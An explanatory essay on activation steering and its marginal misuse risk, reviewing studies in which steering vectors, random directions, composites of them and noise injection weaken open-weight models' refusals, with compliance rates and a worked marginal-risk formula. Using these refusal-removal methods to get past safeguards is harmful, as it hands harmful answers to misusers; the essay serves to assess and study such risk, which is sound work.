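# Activation steering and misuse: what new interpretability tools add to the ability to manipulate language models

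## What it means to read and write a model's internal activations

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work internally, have built tools to read and write these activations. Reading means inferring from the activations what the model represents, for instance that a passage is in French. Writing, which includes steering, means altering the activations so that the model behaves differently.

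Researchers publish most of this work openly, and a person who can use it to make a model more polite can also try to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. People disagree about whether publication gives such a person anything new. The argument that it doesn't depends on four premises: that crude methods, such as flooding a model with bulk input or adding random noise to its activations, already succeed; that the people who could use steering could also use these methods; that steering achieves nothing further; and that what holds for small models, where most of the experiments take place, also holds for large ones. Judging any of these premises requires some knowledge of how the tools work.

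### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of their input into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that most interpretability researchers now use. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes an update and adds it back. The paper calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Some components of a layer move information from one token's vector to another's, while others process each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process with that token added to the input.

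Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. The largest models hold tens of thousands of numbers per token at each layer.

Layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, so a contribution persists until a later layer removes it. This makes steering possible. If somebody adds their own vector at layer 15, the weights stay the same, but the remaining layers process the altered state and produce the next-token probabilities from it, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes.

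### Concepts as directions

A vector of 4,096 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in that space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's popularity to an older finding about word vectors, that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". If this pattern holds for other pairs, adding one fixed vector to the vector for a male word gives approximately the vector for its female counterpart.

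Some of the evidence comes from a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers instead had it classify pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move, accuracy reached 99%. The information did lie along a direction, but people had not thought to look for that direction at first.

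There are also theoretical reasons to expect models to represent features as directions. Layers read from the stream and add to it through linear operations, which handle directions easily. A high-dimensional space also has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features a model can store this way grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

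The hypothesis fails as a universal claim. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as models arranging the days of the week in a circle. They also distinguish a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are), and fairly object that the weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. Steering requires only such an approximation for the particular concept, model and layer involved.

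### Building a steering vector and adding it

Suppose that somebody wants a model's replies to sound more formal. They collect formal texts and casual texts, run both sets through the model, and record the activations at one layer. The steering vector *v* is the mean activation over the formal texts minus the mean activation over the casual texts. Later, while the model is writing a reply, their code adds *v* to the activation *x* at that layer, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

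x' = x + αv

A positive α pushes towards formality and a negative α towards casualness.

This example of the arithmetic uses invented activations of three numbers each. Two formal texts give (2, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 1), with a mean of (3, 1, 2). Two casual texts give (1, 3, 2) and (1, 1, 2), with a mean of (1, 2, 2). Subtracting the casual mean from the formal mean gives v = (2, −1, 0). The third number differs between the two formal texts, perhaps because it tracks their subject, but its mean is the same for formal and casual texts, so it is 0 in v. The recipe uses many examples so that such differences average out. Now the model is about to answer a request for a dinner invitation, and its activation is x = (1, 2, 5).

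| α | x' | Length of x' | Third number after rescaling x' to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3, 5) | 5.9 | 0.85 |
| 0 | (1, 2, 5) | 5.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | (3, 1, 5) | 5.9 | 0.85 |
| 10 | (21, −8, 5) | 23.0 | 0.22 |

The last column matters because transformers rescale the vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. At α = 1, the reply becomes more formal, and its subject, dinner, which the third number represents, is almost unaffected. At α = 10, the third number is still 5, but the formality component is so much larger that, after rescaling, dinner makes up very little of the vector the later layers receive.

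Real models behave much like this. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) built a formality vector from a hundred sentence pairs like "I need to go" and "I gotta go". They added it inside UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text and images. Asked for an email inviting a friend to dinner, the model opened with "Hey" at α = −16 and "Dear" at α = +16. Over twenty prompts for messages to a friend, the number of contractions fell from 49 to 0. The same vector changed little when the model described a bowl of fruit. At high strength, the vector began to alter content as well as tone, turning an apology for a noisy party into a claim that the noise was not the writer's fault.

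Raising α further makes the text incoherent. For eight other concepts, such as happy versus sad, Zeng and colleagues raised α in three models until the output broke down. The concept showed most clearly at about 40% of that range, where fluency had already dropped to around three quarters of normal, and beyond that fluency collapsed. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found the same pattern when steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As α increased, the intended trait grew stronger, peaked at low to moderate values and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily.

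Values of α from different studies are not comparable, since one team may scale its vectors to length 1 and another may not. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's typical length. In the toy example, that fraction is about 0.4 at α = 1 and 4 at α = 10. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and looked for the strongest setting that lowered accuracy on three general-knowledge and reasoning tests by no more than a fixed amount. Settings that met this limit on the data used to choose them often failed on fresh questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% kept both the behaviour and the accuracy, compared with 72.7% at three points. Sampling noise may account for some of the failures at one point, because the lower end of a confidence interval had to stay within the limit.

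### Reading tools, and what ties reading to writing

The simplest reading tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one property, as in the Othello case. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. Lenses turn activations into words. The logit lens takes the vector at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final conversion into tokens, skipping the remaining layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, partway through a sentence about the animal that spins webs. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The logit lens tends to give gibberish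 at early layers. The newer Jacobian lens reduces this problem by correcting for the average effect of the layers still to come.

Reading and writing can use the same vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a method that extracts one direction per concept and layer, which serves as either a classifier or a control. In the toy example, multiplying an activation by v = (2, −1, 0) entry by entry and adding up the results gives scores of 3 and 7 for the two formal texts and −1 and 1 for the two casual ones. A cut-off of 2 separates them, so v can be used to detect formality. The dinner request scores 0 before steering and 5 after steering at α = 1, so the detector now classes it as formal.

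A reading tool can also supply the steering vector. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. They fed it sentences in which the same word was sometimes slang and sometimes literal ("my car looks sick", "before I'm sick") and ranked the features by how much more often each was active on the slang uses. At each of two layers, nine or ten features ranked in the top hundred in English, Hebrew and Russian alike. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, no shuffle produced more than seven such features. Steering with the shared features changed the formality of the output in all three languages, and in six others that weren't used to find them.

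That last step also tested the reading. A probe or a lens can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The usual way to find out is to change the activation and see how the output changes. However, being able to read information from activations does not guarantee that writing to them will work. Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the two sets of example activations were and how well the resulting vector steered the model.

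### Prompting, fine-tuning and weight editing

Prompting changes a model's input without directly editing its computation, and for many purposes it is hard to improve on. On a 100-point scale, Bas and Novak's Llama model scored 90.8 for personality traits when steered and 87.9 when prompted. For imitating public figures, which takes knowledge as well as manner, it scored only 51.4 when steered and 89.1 when prompted. Average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, though the steered average covers all their trials and probably includes settings where α was too high.

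In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove, under assumptions that fit ordinary models, that the probability of any prompt exactly reproducing a steered internal state is zero. They warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a text-only user could get the same behaviour. The warning is right, but the theorem doesn't show that prompts can't produce that behaviour, since it applies equally to a steering vector too small to change a single word of the output. A prompt may well produce the same reply from a different internal state, and only experiments can settle whether one does.

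Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. Weight editing also changes the weights, but it calculates changes to a chosen few directly, without a training run. Steering needs no weight updates, so it takes far less compute than fine-tuning, as *VIAS* (2026) notes, and it stops when the user switches it off. Adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as changing a constant inside the layer, so a user who controls the weights can make some kinds of steering permanent by editing them.

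### Where deployed models run

What a person can do with any of this depends on how they reach the model. White-box access reaches the weights and activations; black-box access only sends text and receives text. People use deployed models in four main ways:

- A hosted closed model runs on a company's servers, and the company keeps the weights. Users have black-box access. The company itself can steer.
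- A hosted open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, but which a hosting company runs for its customers. They usually get text only, though nothing stops them from fetching the weights and running the model elsewhere.
- With a model run locally, on the user's own or rented hardware, the user has full white-box access.
- Some services could offer steering as a feature. The provider keeps control of the machine and lets users choose a direction and a strength, which amounts to partial write access within whatever limits the provider sets.

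### Attack success rate

Studies of misuse mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. This rate means little without the rate for the same model and requests under no attack, or under a cruder one.

A judge, usually another language model, decides what counts as an answer, and judges make mistakes. Zeng and colleagues gave theirs the easier task of saying which of two outputs was happier or cleaner. On 320 pairs, its agreement with the majority view of three people was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also told the judge to ignore quality, so broken or repetitive text could still count as showing the concept. This was reasonable because they measured fluency separately, but an attack success rate scored the same way would count harmful-sounding gibberish from a strong steering vector as a success.

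A rate also depends on which responses are counted in the denominator. Bas and Novak treated refusals, and items for which the judge gave no clear score, as missing data. In a study of harmful requests, leaving out refusals would push the attack's success rate towards 100% even if the attack had no effect.

Even an accurate compliance rate can include answers that are fluent but wrong. This is a particular problem with small models, which may agree to explain something they do not know enough to explain. A high rate on such a model is good evidence that its refusals have failed, but much weaker evidence that anybody could use its answers to do harm.

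## What counts as added misuse capability

A new way of getting a model to answer harmful requests adds to misuse only if the person using it could not already get the same result some other way. A steering method's attack success rate can't settle this on its own. The useful comparison is with the best that the same person could have done before the method existed, and the difference between the two is the method's marginal misuse capability. For a person with access *a*, budget *c* and skill *s*:

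added capability = B(M + T; a, c, s) − B(M; a, c, s)

M is the set of methods that people already have, T is the new tool, and B is the best result that this person can get from a given set of methods. Access, budget and skill are the same in both terms, because otherwise the difference would include gains from more money or expertise. The person keeps the old methods when T arrives, so the difference is never negative. M + T includes combinations of T with older methods, so a tool that is weak by itself can still add something if it makes an older method work better. A tool that is worse than the existing methods and doesn't improve any of them adds zero.

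### One tool, several baselines

The numbers in this example are invented. An open-weight model answers 5 of 100 harmful test requests when asked directly. A known prompting trick gets 45 answers and costs nothing. Adding random noise to the activations gets 70, takes some programming and costs $15 in rented computing. Fine-tuning gets 82, takes the same programming skill and costs $200. Then somebody publishes a steering tool that gets 80, takes some programming and costs $20.

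| Who uses the tool | Best result without it | Best result with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer with $20 who knows no other method | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| A programmer with $20 who knows them all | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| A programmer with $200 who knows them all | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Somebody with text access only | 45 | 45 | 0 |

A paper that compares its method only with asking the model directly will report the figure of 75. That figure is right for a programmer who has never heard of prompting tricks, noise or fine-tuning, but someone who reads papers on steering has probably heard of at least one of them.

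The two programmers who know all the methods differ only in budget. The tool doesn't get anyone past 82, but with it, $20 gets a person almost as far as $200 would without it, so it lowers the cost. A claim that a tool adds nothing should therefore specify the budget.

Skill is harder to hold fixed, because people can use each other's work. Somebody who can run a downloaded model but can't program gets nothing from the tool directly. If a programmer uses it to make a permanently altered copy of the model and posts the copy online, the same person goes from 45 to 80. But if a fine-tuned copy that scores 82 was already online, the new copy adds nothing for them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single modification can put a model with compromised safeguards in the hands of many users. A baseline for unskilled people therefore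 has to include whatever skilled people have already put online.

Gains are also easy to misread when they are given as percentages. A tool that raises the number of answers from 1 to 2 doubles it, and one that raises it from 70 to 80 adds only 14%, but the second tool gives ten times as many new answers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by comparing deaths from heart attacks and sharks. Heart attacks kill so many more people that a 5% rise in those deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

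### Marginal risk in six steps

Added capability isn't the same as added harm, since defences may stop people from doing anything with it. The usual framework for getting from one to the other comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it to assess the release of open-weight models, and they define marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An assessment has six steps:

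1. Identify the threat: which misuse, how people would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against distributing abuse imagery).
4. Give the evidence of marginal risk, in the light of steps 2 and 3. A model may only repeat what is on Wikipedia, or produce phishing emails that existing filters catch no matter who wrote them. It may also enable something new, or produce more than existing defences can handle.
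5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models in two cases. They judged it low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers have long had tools for this, the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open-weight models, and defenders could use the models too, with better access to their own systems. They judged the risk considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and cruder face-swapping tools had existed for years, but open-weight image models let people with little skill produce images of a specific person on a laptop or even a phone. There had been several incidents, and defending against such use looked hard.

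These judgements date from February 2024, and the one about vulnerabilities in particular depends on how capable the models are, so it would have to be redone for current models. The contrast between the cases is less dated. Both involve open weights and had older tools as a baseline, but they differed in how much the new models improved on those tools and whether anybody could respond.

The team also assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They note that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but it can't show by itself that marginal risk has increased. Progress has been slow on at least the first step. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their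 systems.

For a steering method, marginal misuse capability belongs in step 4 of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. It doesn't account for defences, so a positive value doesn't show that publication would increase harm. A value of zero is more informative, because a method that doesn't improve anyone's results at any budget gives defenders nothing new to deal with. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of release, covers only threats that somebody has thought of, and can't make developers and platforms coordinate.

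### When the baseline moves

The set of existing methods, M, which the discussion so far takes as given, grows with each publication, and people disagree about whether the baseline should grow with it. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen and Alaga (2025) distinguish two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

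The choice of baseline matters because small increments add up. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds at most 5 points to what misusers can achieve, and ten releases in a row add 4 points each. Every release passes when compared with the situation just before it, but together they add 40 points, a total that appears in none of the ten assessments. A percentage limit allows more growth over time because the increases compound. If each release may increase risk by 10% over the last, risk can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk.

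There is still a serious argument for the moving baseline. Somebody deciding whether to release a model or publish a method can only affect what happens next. If an equally good alternative is already public, holding back loses the benefits of release and protects nobody. AI companies have applied this reasoning to their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to other companies' models. Anthropic said in its framework at the time that it might lower its own safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small.

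Williams and colleagues point out that, for misuse, this reasoning needs at least three conditions. Bad actors must know about the riskier alternative, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using both together. They rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. All three apply to methods as well as models. An obscure attack known to only three specialists is hardly part of the baseline for everyone else, so a paper that explains it clearly, with working code, can add capability without containing a new idea.

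Even when the conditions hold, the moving baseline works poorly for harms that have several sufficient causes. Williams and colleagues use the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. The worker would still have fallen ill if any single mine were removed from this history, but some courts hold all five liable. Similarly, if five research groups publish equally good methods for removing refusals, each adds nothing given the other four, although the five together may have added a lot. The order of arrival also matters. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* calculated, from assumed probabilities, that two developers racing to build superintelligent AI would bring an 86.4% chance of catastrophe and three an 89.28% chance. The third developer appears to add little risk only because the other two came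 first.

A moving baseline is much less dangerous when there is also a ceiling on total risk, which stops the increments from accumulating indefinitely. Such ceilings are mostly missing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. A fixed baseline is feasible, though laborious. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that first estimates the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add.

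For steering, each baseline is useful for a different question. A research group deciding whether to publish a refinement should compare it with everything already public, including earlier steering methods. For the question of whether interpretability research as a whole has added misuse capability, the baseline should include only methods developed without that research, namely prompting, fine-tuning, flooding and noise. The second comparison is needed because a series of papers could together add significant misuse capability even if each adds only a little to the last.

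### Compliance, correctness and harm

The definition also leaves open what counts as a "result". An attack leads to harm only if the model complies with the request, its answer is correct, and the answer helps a person do something harmful that they couldn't have done otherwise. Attack success rates measure only whether the model complies.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals, affect the correctness of its answers. A jailbroken model's instructions for building a weapon are hard to check, so the researchers made models refuse questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then attacked them with eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. They couldn't retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded school mathematics problems to be about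 bombs and drug trafficking, which the model's safety training made it refuse. A parallel set about unicorns and magic potions controlled for the odd wording.

They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original model's accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when the jailbroken model answers) / original accuracy

Refusals don't count as wrong answers here, so the tax measures lost accuracy separately from compliance. It ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of the school mathematics problems right. One attack that reworded the request had a tax of 91%, which leaves about 8% right. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing largely preserved accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time but reduced accuracy by as much as 26%.

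Across attacks, the team found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore put a less useful one first. If one method gets answers to 95% of requests and 10% of those answers are correct, it yields about 10 correct answers per hundred requests. Another method that gets answers to 60% of requests, with 90% of them correct, yields 54.

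The tax did not shrink with model size either. It was similarly high for most attacks on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It also did not rise steadily with problem difficulty, though the worst attack removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition mathematics.

None of the eight jailbreaks was a steering method, so the study doesn't measure how much capability a model loses under steering. Bas and Novak found that strong steering makes text less coherent, so there is reason to expect some loss, but a weak vector that affects little except refusal might cause almost none. The study also used models from 2024 and treated refusing mathematics as a stand-in for refusing dangerous requests. I still think a comparison of attacks that reports only compliance leaves out the loss of capability, which can vary more than tenfold.

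Measuring whether a correct answer helps anybody is harder, because it takes people and time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

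Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. With completion rates this low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The team had planned for rates of around 19% and 40%. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is compatible with no benefit and with more than a doubling, but it makes a very large benefit for novices unlikely. People with the models also got further through the procedures, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

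In the participants' chat logs, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For a task that involved assembling DNA, however, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors that novices would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, separate filters that screen for dangerous content, so the participants already had much of what a tool for removing safeguards would have given them. For novices doing this kind of work with models of that date, such a tool could hardly have added more than the models did. The trial doesn't establish this limit for trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or for later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is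 also weak evidence about misuse that happens entirely in text or code, such as fraud, which requires no manual skill.

### The argument in four premises

These distinctions make it possible to state more exactly the four premises behind the claim that publishing steering research adds no misuse capability:

1. Crude methods, meaning flooding and undirected disturbance, already get models to answer harmful requests.
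2. The people who could use steering could also use crude methods.
3. Steering achieves nothing that crude methods don't.
4. What holds for small models holds for large deployed ones.

In terms of the formula, the argument is that the baseline is high, that the same person can do no more with the new tools than without them, and that this is also true for the models that matter.

The claim that crude methods already work would be wrong if these methods left refusals mostly intact on deployed models, or if they produced compliance without correct answers. Noise that disrupts a model enough to stop it refusing may also stop it answering correctly, so a fair test would check the answers for accuracy as well as count them. Even if crude methods fail, steering doesn't necessarily add misuse capability, because it might fail too, or fine-tuning might already be enough.

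The claim about who can use what requires only that everyone who can steer a model can also use crude methods to the same effect. It doesn't matter that some people, such as those with only text access, can flood a model but can't steer it. The claim would fail if a service let customers choose a steering direction but blocked very long inputs and gave no other access to the activations. Differences in the skill, time and money required also count. If a packaged steering tool takes one click and the crude alternative takes a week of trial and error, the same people can use both only in theory.

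A single well-controlled comparison could refute the claim that steering achieves nothing more than crude methods do. Steering would have to produce more correct answers at equal access, cost and skill, or the same number for much less money. Showing that steering combined with a crude method beats either alone would also refute the claim. Researchers who published a steering method for removing refusals have described it as only marginally lowering the bar for misuse, so they acknowledge a small gain. Steering may also offer gains that can't be measured by counting answered requests, such as changing one behaviour without affecting the rest of the model, or learning something from the activations that helps with a different attack.

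This premise compares steering with crude methods, while the definition compares it with the best existing method of any kind. In the invented example, the steering tool beat noise by 10 points but added nothing for a programmer who could afford fine-tuning. So the conclusion can be true even if the premise is false, at least for people with enough money and skill to fine-tune.

Whether small-model results apply to large models depends on the gap in success rates between steering and crude methods, and much less on the absolute rates. If large models resist both better than small ones do, the gap may well stay at zero. But if noise and flooding stop working as models grow while steering continues to work, a gap will open that no small-model experiment would have shown. Costs could also change the comparison. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing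 power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Fine-tuning that costs $200 on a small model may be unaffordable on a very large one, so a steering method that needs no training run could add a good deal for people who can barely afford to run the model. Getting past a large model's refusals may also be worth more to a misuser, because large models know more.

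## How well crude methods already work

The first premise is that crude methods already get models to answer harmful requests. It covers two quite different methods, flooding a model with text and disturbing its activations at random. There is much better evidence that random disturbance works.

### Flooding

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported that very long prompts weakened the refusals of leading models of the time, and that the effect grew with prompt length. Other researchers have got past refusals with dense, convoluted wording. In a 2025 stress test, however, more than 3,200 tokens of adversarial text did not weaken refusals.

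That failure counts against the simplest version of the claim, that any large amount of text will work. It doesn't rule out much else, because 3,200 tokens is only about 2,400 English words and current models accept prompts many times longer. The successful attempts used text that people had written for the purpose, so its content may have mattered more than its length. Flooding sometimes works, but these results don't provide a baseline success rate for current models.

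### Steering in random directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering can unintentionally break a model's refusals. They steered open-weight models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1), with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and recorded how often the models complied with harmful requests. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 in ten categories, including malware, fraud, physical harm and disinformation.

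The team tested a thousand random directions and a thousand features from a sparse autoencoder that the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The random directions were lists of random numbers, scaled to a fixed length and added to the activations like any other steering vector. Each feature represented a recognisable concept. The team didn't select any of the vectors for a connection with refusal.

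*The Rogue Scalpel*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports in its abstract that steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1 and 13%. Its first version gave 2 to 27%, a range that still circulates. Averaged over all 100 requests, random directions produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% on Qwen2.5 7B.

The sparse-autoencoder features also averaged 4.6%. In some comparisons they beat random directions by 1 to 4 points, but overall they were about as likely as random directions to break a refusal. The comparison is more informative about accidents than about attacks, because the features stood for concepts unrelated to refusal, and somebody who wanted to remove refusals would use a vector built for that. It therefore doesn't support the third premise, that steering achieves nothing more than crude methods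 do.

Single random directions also generalised poorly. On Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of the 1,000 worked on at least five of the 100 requests, and on Qwen2.5 7B 313 did. Luck alone would produce similar counts, so they are not evidence that some directions are unusually dangerous. If every direction had the same independent 4.6% chance of working on each request, about 490 in 1,000 would work on five or more, and at 3.8% about 330 would. A direction that worked on a request from one category was hardly more likely than any other to work on a request from a different category.

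The features were less uniform. Korznikov and colleagues found that 817 of the 1,000 made the model comply with at least one harmful request, and the most potent worked on 35. (The paper gives two counts for features that worked on at least five: 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption.) No feature came close to working on all the requests, so anyone who relies on single vectors of either kind has to search again for each new request. A company that offers steering as a service also can't find the dangerous features by testing them on a handful of requests.

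The steering vectors for the 30 features that broke the most requests barely align with the direction that earlier researchers identified as governing refusal in the model. The team measured an average cosine similarity of 0.027, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction, so 0.027 is close to chance. The vectors seem to disrupt something more diffuse than a single direction.

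The team used a public Goodfire service that let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a feature for "brand identity", which a safety reviewer would probably have approved, and kept the default settings. The paper prints answers to five harmful requests. In some, the model gave a disclaimer and then complied, and in others it presented the harmful text as fiction. These chosen examples show that steering can produce harmful answers, but not how often it does. Some answers may also be of little use. The phishing email, for example, has placeholders where the link and the login form should be, and the rest takes no special skill to write.

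A person can do better than a single random direction without understanding the model. Korznikov and colleagues also combined random directions into a composite and tested it on requests they hadn't used to make it. Averaged across models, compliance was about four times as high as with single random directions. On Falcon 3 7B, it rose from 5.7% to 63.4%. On Llama 3.1 70B, it reached 50.4%, about double the rate for single random directions. On Qwen2.5 32B, the composite did worse than single random directions.

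The composite takes more work than one random direction, but it is still a crude method because a programmer can use it without knowing what any of its components represent. With it, the baseline for a persistent programmer is much higher than the 4.6% average. The team had also tuned the steering strength for this experiment, which is probably why single random directions got about 25% on the 70B model, well above the headline range.

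### Noise throughout the model

A random direction pushes every token the same way. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, instead used fresh noise, meaning random numbers centred on zero, throughout the model's activations. They put harmful requests to ten open-weight models and repeated each test 12 times with different noise. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. For the seven models on which the method could be measured properly, the harmful share of answers changed as follows:

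| Model | Without noise | Highest average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 31% |
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2% | 16% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30% | 35% |

Two of the other three models, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B retrained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 model, complied with about 70% of the requests before any noise was added, so there were few refusals for the noise to remove. The method failed on the third, Qwen2.5 7B, which went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no text at all as the noise increased.

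Shahani and Scheutz suspect that Qwen2.5 resisted because its developers had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to discourage harmful answers, but one model isn't enough evidence to establish the cause. Qwen2.5 is still vulnerable to some random disturbance, since random directions in the steering experiments got harmful answers from the same model, though only 3.8% of the time.

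The reported effect sizes need some care. They are values of Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, and here the values run from 1.26 for Yi to 9.29 for Gemma 2B. But every run used the same requests, and without noise every run gave exactly the same rate, so the spread was tiny. Gemma 2B's compliance rose by 26.4 points, and its rate under noise had a standard deviation of 2.84 points across runs:

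d = 26.4 / 2.84 = 9.3

A d of 9.3 means that the rise recurs very reliably on these particular requests. The relevant figure for judging misuse is the size of the rise, which was about 30 points at most and 5 points for Yi.

One experiment helps show whether noise also makes the answers worse. Shahani and Scheutz gave the DeepSeek-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B 15 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. It solved 4 without noise and between 3.2 and 4.2 on average at the three mildest noise levels. Its reasoning kept its overall structure at higher levels too. They conclude that reasoning "remains largely intact".

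Noise that weakened refusals also sharply reduced problem-solving. At the noise level where the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B complied with 9% of harmful requests, the DeepSeek-trained version solved an average of 0.8 of the 15 problems. At the level where the ordinary model complied with 22%, it solved 1.4. These scores are 80% and 65% lower than without noise, losses comparable to those from the worse jailbreaks in Nikolić and colleagues' study of lost accuracy. If the 65% loss also applied to harmful requests, 22 answers in 100 would be worth about 8 from the undisturbed model.

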